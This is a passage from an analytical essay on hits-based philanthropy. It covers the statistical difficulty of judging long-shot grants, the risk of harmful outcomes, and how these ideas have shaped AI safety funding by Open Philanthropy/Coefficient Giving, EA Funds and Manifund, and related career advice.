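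Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, but together they remove most of the usual protections against bad judgement. Karnofsky expects an ideal hit to look like a poor decision to outsiders, based on thin evidence and the enthusiasm of a small circle, but most poor decisions look like that too. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is a potential hit, and that all potential hits and half of the other proposals look strange. Learning that a proposal looks strange then raises the chance that it is a potential hit from 1% to only about 2%.

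Funders therefore have to choose projects mainly by the principles he keeps. They should assess a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are close to the three parts of Cotton-Barratt's first factor. They should rely on specialists who know a field and its people deeply, and leave decisions to very few of them, because a compromise among many people is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. They should support strong leaders with few conditions. They should also hesitate over projects that would suit another funder, who may be about to pay for them anyway or may have turned them down for a good reason.

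Karnofsky admits that hits-based giving can look like arrogance and carries a real risk of it, but he thinks the two differ in observable ways. An arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions, and may decide that the ends justify the means. A good hits-based funder admits doubt while making large bets, works hard to understand the case against them, and does not deceive or coerce anyone, however high the expected value seems.

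Coefficient Giving has since added safeguards. It does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and its staff forecast each grant's odds of success and check those forecasts later. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose the safer grant even when the riskier one has a higher estimated impact. This is another case of regression to the mean. If grants a funder rates at 10% actually succeed 5% of the time, Karnofsky's risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one.

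### Why it is hard to learn from the results

A funder might hope to discover such an error from experience. Suppose it makes 20 independent grants like Karnofsky's risky one, believing each has a 10% chance of success. The table compares the results it could expect if the true chance is 10% with those if it is 1%.

| Hits among 20 grants | True chance 10% | True chance 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 82% |
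| One | 27% | 17% |
| Two or more | 61% | 2% |

Twenty safe grants would prevent 10,000 deaths, as many as two hits. A funder who seeks hits and judges the odds correctly therefore has a 39% chance of getting fewer than two and preventing fewer deaths than a cautious funder. A funder who overestimates the odds by a factor of ten prevents only 1,000 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe grants would.

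If each grant has a 1% chance of being a hit, 20 failures in a row are nearly seven times as likely as they would be if the chance were 10%. This is real evidence for the 1% figure, but a funder who began ten times as confident in 10% would still lean towards 10%. Exactly one hit in 20 grants is weaker evidence, because it is only 1.6 times as likely at 10% as at 1%. Few funders will worry after a famous success that they were lucky. To have a 95% chance of at least one hit, a funder needs 29 grants if the true chance is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%.

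These figures rest on the assumption that everyone can recognise a hit. Open Philanthropy intended to publish detailed reviews of its grants but abandoned the plan within a few years. Morgan Davis explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018) that staff had found closely tracking each grant "isn't very informative" when most grants are long shots. They switched to informal calls about every six months. Clear successes and failures were rare, especially in advocacy and in building new fields.

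Even grants that looked like clear successes or failures were hard to judge. Open Philanthropy had given $3 million to campaigns that persuaded more than 200 American companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which would affect about 225 million birds. But Davis noted that much or all of this might have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before the funding. Another grant was meant to help 150 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States but helped only 58, so Open Philanthropy did not renew it. Two of the farms involved then obtained 59 more visas on their own.

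Davis is right that we learn very little from one failed long shot, but the argument is weaker for a large collection of grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone. Among 200 long shots, a 10% success rate would produce about 20 hits and a 1% rate about two. That difference is easy to detect if someone has defined a hit beforehand and is willing to wait for the results.

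### Has anyone counted the hits?

Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, proposed such a count in 2016 and offered $1,500 to whoever did it. One version of his plan was to add up the good done by the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000, then divide it by everything those foundations had spent. He would be convinced if the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people. This method addresses the flaw in Karnofsky's historical argument because it includes the money spent on failures.

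A volunteer took up the project in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague raised the payment to $2,000 and drew up a more detailed plan. The volunteer would rate 20 large funders of foreign aid by how much they relied on hits or on proven programmes, then choose 40 grants from the ten that best fitted either description. Wildeford and his colleague would rank the grants without knowing who had made them. By August the project had stalled because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

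Nobody seems to have completed the count since, for foundations in general or for Coefficient Giving. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that he had struggled for years to describe its track record crisply. He then lists its biggest wins, including late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, changes to American housing law, and better conditions for over three billion farm animals. He does not say how many grants of each kind failed or what they cost. The first win on the list, more than 100,000 lives saved, came from health programmes already backed by good evidence, so it does not support betting on long shots.

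Coefficient Giving names some disappointments. Its funding for gene drives, a genetic technique for controlling malarial mosquitoes, has advanced the science but has not yet saved any lives. Its grantees also called for pandemic spending, most of which Congress never authorised. Its staff's forecasts could be used to calculate a success rate, but the funder has not published one.

### The other heavy tail

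Wildeford's count would divide the good that foundations did by what they spent, and a thorough version would also have to subtract any harm. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested in a bad company, but a donor who backs a bad project can make the world worse, and that harm is not limited to the amount donated.

*Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020) argues that effective altruists have neglected the possibility that impact has a heavy left tail, where projects do great damage. Its Heavy Tail Hypothesis, a strong form of the claim that impact is heavy-tailed, is that the best options do orders of magnitude more good than the average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea think that much of effective altruism's appeal depends on this hypothesis, and that it supports hits-based giving in particular. They then argue that the usual reasons for believing in a heavy right tail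 of great successes also support a heavy left tail.

Some of the reasons to expect extreme successes are also reasons to expect extreme harms. One is that there are examples of both. Another is that the market in good works is inefficient. If donors do not reliably find the best projects, they cannot be relied on to abandon the worst ones either. A third is that impact is the product of many factors. A product of positive numbers is always positive, so this reason applies to harm only if some projects push in the wrong direction. In those projects, a large scale and a skilled team increase the damage, just as they would have increased the benefit.

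Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that anyone who pursues a big goal might crowd out somebody who would have done it better, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. Suppose that a funder's grantee has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but discourages a rival who had a 15% chance. The grant leads to 250 more deaths on average, although the grantee never harms anyone. If the grantee succeeds, the funder will count the grant as a hit. Karnofsky's preference for neglected problems reduces this risk, since a rival is less likely to exist, but it also makes a bad first attempt more influential.

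A heavy left tail changes how a funder should judge a whole class of projects. Suppose 99 out of 100 projects save ten lives each and the other one causes 2,000 deaths. Together, the 100 projects cause a net loss of 1,010 lives. MacAskill's suggestion that a class is worth roughly as much as its best member would be badly wrong here. Kokotajlo and Oprea think that whole categories such as foreign aid or billionaire philanthropy could be harmful on balance. If so, an altruist might do the most good by stopping a harmful project, which would put that opportunity in the right tail.

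If Karnofsky's risky grant had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 extra deaths, and an 85% rather than 90% chance of doing nothing, its expected value would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 250. A 10% chance of causing those deaths would reduce it to zero. So would a 1% chance of causing 50,000 extra deaths, and a funder could make dozens of such grants without any of them causing that harm.

Nobody has shown that the left tail is this heavy. People who choose projects are trying to do good, so large benefits should be more common than large harms of the same size. About a fifth of the American social programmes in the data described earlier did harm, but the average effect was still clearly positive. Kokotajlo and Oprea make a stronger case that funders cannot ignore the left tail than they do for any estimate of its size.

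Karnofsky partly addresses this in his essay. He advises funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to be more cautious and look harder for counterarguments when the worst case is bad. But he uses the best case to judge how important a project is, and the worst case mainly to decide how carefully to investigate it. If both tails are heavy, funders also have to subtract possible harm when they estimate expected value. Coefficient Giving now looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable", which is a stricter standard, though it does not define the word. Karnofsky also says that his historical examples illustrate the size of an impact, not whether it was good. Admirers and opponents of the conservative legal movement, for example, would disagree about whether its impact was a large benefit or a large harm.

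### What the label can excuse

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Helena, an American organisation with both a charitable and an investment arm. Open Philanthropy's one-sentence description of the grant's purpose was that it would support Helena's work on health security policy. The following year, an anonymous critic publicly asked what had justified the grant. The critic, who worked in the same field and had once applied unsuccessfully for a job at Open Philanthropy, could find no record of relevant work by Helena. In old press reports, representatives of two people Helena had named as participants also denied that they were involved, although Helena's founder maintained that both were.

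Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the funder's biosecurity work and had investigated the grant, replied that he had made reference calls about Helena's claims and considered similar concerns. He had concluded that there was enough of a case for a "hits-based bet", especially since the bar for funding was lower at the time, but he did not say what a hit would have been. He had no conflict of interest, and his only contact with Helena had been three phone calls and some email.

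Calling the grant hits-based is a fair answer to some of the criticism. A hits-based funder can support a newcomer to a field, and a failed project doesn't by itself show that the decision was bad. But as one participant in the discussion pointed out, the funder still needs specific reasons to think the project could achieve something very large. The hits-based argument also doesn't answer doubts about an applicant's honesty, because a small chance of great success doesn't make the applicant's claims more reliable. Snyder-Beattie said he had checked those claims, but outsiders could not tell how well.

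Calling the grant hits-based also doesn't fully excuse publishing so little of the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky gave up on persuading every reader, but he still aimed to publish a decision's main pros and cons, its key premises and the process behind it. The one published sentence about health security contains none of these. Discretion may have been justified, since publicity can spoil policy work. One commenter suggested letting a few trusted outsiders read the reasoning in confidence and report only whether both the grant and the secrecy seemed reasonable.

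Helena later brought senior figures from government, industry and universities to a meeting at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center, which led to a statement on biosecurity and AI. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) records a workshop on the same subject that Helena held with the research organisation in January 2026. Another commenter, returning to the discussion after six months, thought that Helena's recent work had basically justified the grant, and that a success is strong evidence for a long shot while a failure is only weak evidence against it. The reasoning is sound. If good bets succeed 10% of the time and bad ones 1%, a success multiplies by ten the odds that the bet was good, and a failure reduces them by only about 9%. But a meeting and a statement are not yet a success of that kind. Under the definitions Open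 Philanthropy adopted in 2018, publishing a paper counts as an "update", and "impact" requires a major milestone that has probably made the world better or worse.

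## How have these ideas shaped AI safety funding and careers?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm, a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Few people were working on the risks. His biggest doubt had been whether the problem was tractable, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. But he had come to think that some technical problems were already worth studying, and that a foundation could help a young field grow.

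Karnofsky applied the reasoning behind his two $1 million grants to the whole cause of AI safety. Even after allowing for the likelihood that AI would not matter so soon, he judged the stakes higher than those of any American policy issue that Open Philanthropy had taken on. He described the decision to take on this cause as consistent with hits-based giving. At first Open Philanthropy committed mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He also warned that people trying to do good could easily do harm, for example by provoking premature regulation.

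In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It explained the unusual size of the grant partly by its willingness to invest heavily for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was right about OpenAI's importance, but this doesn't show whether the grant did good. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

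### A billion dollars a year

According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

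It is less clear how much of this funding is hits-based. Karnofsky used the term in 2016, and the OpenAI announcement gave the same reasoning without the label. The 2026 announcement describes big bets in which staff have "high conviction", but does not discuss how likely those bets are to fail. Redwood and Epoch already had strong records, so their grants may be fairly safe. Resolution looks more like a long shot, judging by the difficulty of its task. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes two acceptable results: faster progress on alignment, or evidence of why alignment is hard.

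Coefficient Giving has also moved closer to Karnofsky's ideal of leaving decisions to very few people. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with the funder. The stated reason is urgency, since staff think transformative AI may be only a few years away.

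### Small grants and the hope of a home run

Smaller funders are more explicit. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of individual donors, is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund for new projects. It expects "power-law-distributed payoffs", with most grants returning little or nothing and an occasional large success making up for the rest. It tells donors that disagreeing with this approach may be a good reason to give elsewhere. Grants will typically be below $150,000.

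EA Funds says it expects the power law to hold but gives no data for it. The old fund made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, enough to estimate a success rate, but EA Funds says only that it judges the fund to have been highly impactful. The new fund starts with about $1 million, enough for 20 grants of $50,000. That is too few to reliably distinguish a good funder from a bad one, as the earlier table of 20 long shots showed, so readers of the promised quarterly reports will, at least at first, learn more about EA Funds' reasoning than about its success rate.

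Manifund gives budgets to experts, called regrantors, to distribute as they see fit. It argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the programme's value, and it names six such successes.

| Recipient | Manifund's grants | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, alignment research | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution |
| Robert Long, AI consciousness research | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and tested a Claude model for signs of welfare |
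| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, interpretability | $27,500 | Built widely used research tools; Bloom now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | $190,000 | Became the standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $38,000 | Grew to five full-time staff; reported early on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek |
| Apollo Research, AI testing | $335,000 | Grew to about 40 staff; has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |

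These grants total about $740,000, a seventh of the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting. Manifund picked them because they had gone well, but the programme's total spending is known, which is not the case for Karnofsky's historical examples. If one grant did more good than $5.2 million would normally do, it could justify the whole programme, provided that no other grant did great harm. The argument therefore depends on how Manifund values its best grant.

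### What was the Timaeus grant worth?

Timaeus began as a six-month project to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In 2023 it raised $599,700, including $143,000 from four Manifund regrantors. Three years later it merged into Resolution. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants like investments in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this estimate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the cost of all Manifund's regranting so far.

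That figure could easily be too high even as an investment return. Only $108 million of Resolution's grant is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. If only the unconditional part is counted, the return falls to 36-fold and Manifund's stake is worth just under $5.2 million, slightly less than the programme cost. The calculation also ignores dilution. If Timaeus had been a company selling a fifth of itself each year, the 2023 investors' stake would have shrunk by almost half by 2026, reducing the 53-fold return to about 27-fold.

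A more basic problem is that a start-up's price reflects the profit investors expect, while a larger grant is an additional cost. Coefficient Giving's $160 million shows that another funder had confidence in the team, but not that anyone has reduced the risk from AI.

Finding a good use for $32 million is still valuable, but only to the extent that the money does more good there than elsewhere. If it does 10% more good at Resolution than in Coefficient Giving's next-best grant, the gain is worth $3.2 million. Manifund supplied 24% of the 2023 funding, so its share would be about $760,000. That is five times what it gave, an excellent result for one grant, but far less than $5.2 million. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has published an estimate of the real figure.

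Even this assumes that Timaeus needed Manifund's money. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review Manifund published in 2025, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, but he credited the regrantors with helping it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, agreed that it had started months sooner and was "pretty sure" that the early support had also helped attract later funders. Richardson cited numerous papers, and talks at three leading AI companies, as concrete results. These are closer to the goal than a later grant is, though still some way from it.

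Richardson also discussed three regrants that he thought suited the programme less well. One was $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. He worried that such benchmarks help companies train more capable models. If he is right, the grant belongs in the left tail of harmful outcomes and would not appear on a list of successes.

### Criticisms of how funders choose

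*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a critic's 2024 classification of grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, found $28 million of technical safety grants that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for other technical safety work was on course to fall from $62 million in 2022 to $11 million. The critic feared that the world would learn a lot about when dangerous AI appears but be unable to prevent it.

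The classification was rough, since the critic usually relied on a grant's name. Most of the evaluation money also came from one call for proposals, so the share may be a poor guide to longer-term priorities. We also can't compare the $28 million directly with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024, which includes security and fieldbuilding. But the finding was a fair challenge to a funder that claimed to support neglected long shots.

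Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, answered a similar complaint about how little it was funding. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, though staff had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. He was building a new team. The growth since then suggests that staffing was a large part of the problem, although Coefficient Giving's totals do not show how it now divides funding between evaluations and other research.

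Other critics accept that effective altruists choose causes better than mainstream foundations do, but think those foundations have better methods for selecting grants within a cause. Karnofsky's objection to decisions by committee is a reason not to let reviewers choose which grants to make, but reviewers could still help to reject weak proposals. The Canadian raters of inventions described earlier were good at this. A funder could ask outside reviewers to look for fatal flaws without giving them a veto.

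The practical objection is that reviews take time, and Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time. Manifund's solution is to use more part-time grantmakers, on the theory that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible if each person knows a few promising projects that nobody else does, but having more grantmakers also makes the quality of their decisions harder to check.

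### Did safety funding speed up AI?

The most serious charge is that people worried about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. OpenAI's founders set out to build safe AI, and Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it explained at length why OpenAI mattered but did not discuss whether the money might bring dangerous AI closer.

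The main defence of the grant is that OpenAI would have started without it. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky about them, and considered this effectively certain. The participant thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or its other donors would have given more.

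A critic replied that the grant could still have mattered, because research breakthroughs depend partly on luck. In the critic's analogy, OpenAI draws balls from an urn at $1 million each, and 1% of them win. With $100 million to spend, it has a 63% chance of at least one winner, and another $30 million raises this to 73%. With $1 billion, it would almost certainly win without the extra $30 million. OpenAI's original backers had in theory pledged up to $1 billion, and the critic conceded that the grant's effect would be small if that money was really available. The defender thought the analogy was bad because investors in research labs respond to smaller milestones and a good story rather than waiting for a single breakthrough.

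The defence is fairly convincing on the narrow question of whether OpenAI would have existed anyway. But the less the money mattered, the more the case for the grant depends on the board seat. The same participant said Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but that it is hard to tell what difference one board member makes. The defence also does not address the broader charge, which is about people and ideas as well as money. Safety-minded researchers who worked for these companies may have helped them more than any donor did.

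### Does abundant money leave room for hits?

AI safety may receive much more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. Only part of this money would go to AI safety, but 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, so even a tenth of the new money, about $4 billion a year, would greatly increase the field's funding.

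As with mass vaccination, when there are more donors, fewer excellent opportunities should remain unfunded and each funder should get less credit. This weakens the case for paying a lot for a rare hit.

EA Funds argues that early grants become more valuable when funding is abundant, because the field will have too few organisations able to use the money. This case for hits-based giving holds only where good organisations are hard to replace. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on 100 small projects, and one of them grows into an organisation that can spend $100 million. If that organisation does 20% more good with the money than the next-best use would, the gain is worth $20 million, twice what the funder spent. If it does 5% more good, the gain is $5 million, and the funder would have done better to make ordinary grants. More funding could widen this difference by lowering the value of the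 next-best use, but funders who lower their standards may also finance so many similar organisations that the difference disappears.

The money may not last, either. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who works at Manifund, collected comments from about five people. One reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that major donors besides the companies' own staff are also heavily exposed to AI.

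A 10% chance of a crash lowers the expected value of a long shot only slightly, but it matters more for the risk of the whole portfolio. Timaeus took three years and several rounds of funding to reach its present size, and a crash could stop many such projects at once. Failures would then no longer be independent, so a funder could not rely on making many grants to even out its results. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might be acceptable, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

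### Careers

Based on the claim about heavy tails, 80,000 Hours advises people to choose an important problem first, then look for paths that could lead to a hit and weigh their personal fit. This order makes sense if problems differ in value more than a person's predictable performance differs between fields. In the study of physicists described earlier, the top 1% held 3.1% of the total ability factor. A lognormal distribution with that share has a σ of about 0.46, and its 99th percentile is only 2.9 times the median. Someone who would be at the 99th percentile in one field and at the median in another would therefore perform about a third as well after switching. If work on the second problem is ten times as valuable, switching would still more than triple the value of their work.

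But the factor of ten is a judgement about problems that nobody has measured, and physicists who publish for decades are a select group. Someone who can't do the work at all will achieve nothing, however important the problem is.

Pursuing hits is also harder for a person than for a foundation. Someone who tries three projects in a career, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 73% chance of never succeeding, which is hard on them even if it may be fine for the world. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding discourage ambitious safety research, and thanks the people whose risky projects failed. Funders can take on some of this risk by making grants quickly and reliably. EA Funds points out that applicants who wait too long for an answer may settle for a safer job or a PhD.

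80,000 Hours now recommends grantmaking as a career in AI safety because there are too few people to assess projects. Staff at Coefficient Giving agree. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* claims that one colleague "obviously" had far more impact by funding dozens of projects than he would have had as a researcher. It also claims that new grantmakers open up neglected areas that contain "some real gems" as well as mediocre projects. The staff are well informed, but their employer is trying to hire, and the number of projects funded does not show how much those projects achieved.

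Training programmes let people test their fit before anyone makes a large bet on them. In MATS, which is one of the best known, experienced researchers choose and mentor newcomers. Evan Hubinger had mentored Hoogland there before becoming the main regrantor behind Timaeus, and Richardson thinks regranting should use exactly this kind of private knowledge. A mentor probably learns more about a researcher from a few months of working together than from an application form. But people without such a mentor are easier to overlook, which is one reason EA Funds accepts applications from anyone.

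This evidence doesn't establish how unequal the impact of AI safety researchers is. It consists mainly of citations in other sciences and of what happened to a few selected people and projects, such as later grants, jobs and widely used tools. Those outcomes are probably unequal, but they can't show whether the work even helped. In reply to Braun, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand what happens inside neural networks, had probably been bad for AI safety overall because it occupied people who could have done something more useful. Manifund counts its grants for interpretability tools among its best, but if Shlegeris is right, the most popular tools in that field may have done the most harm.
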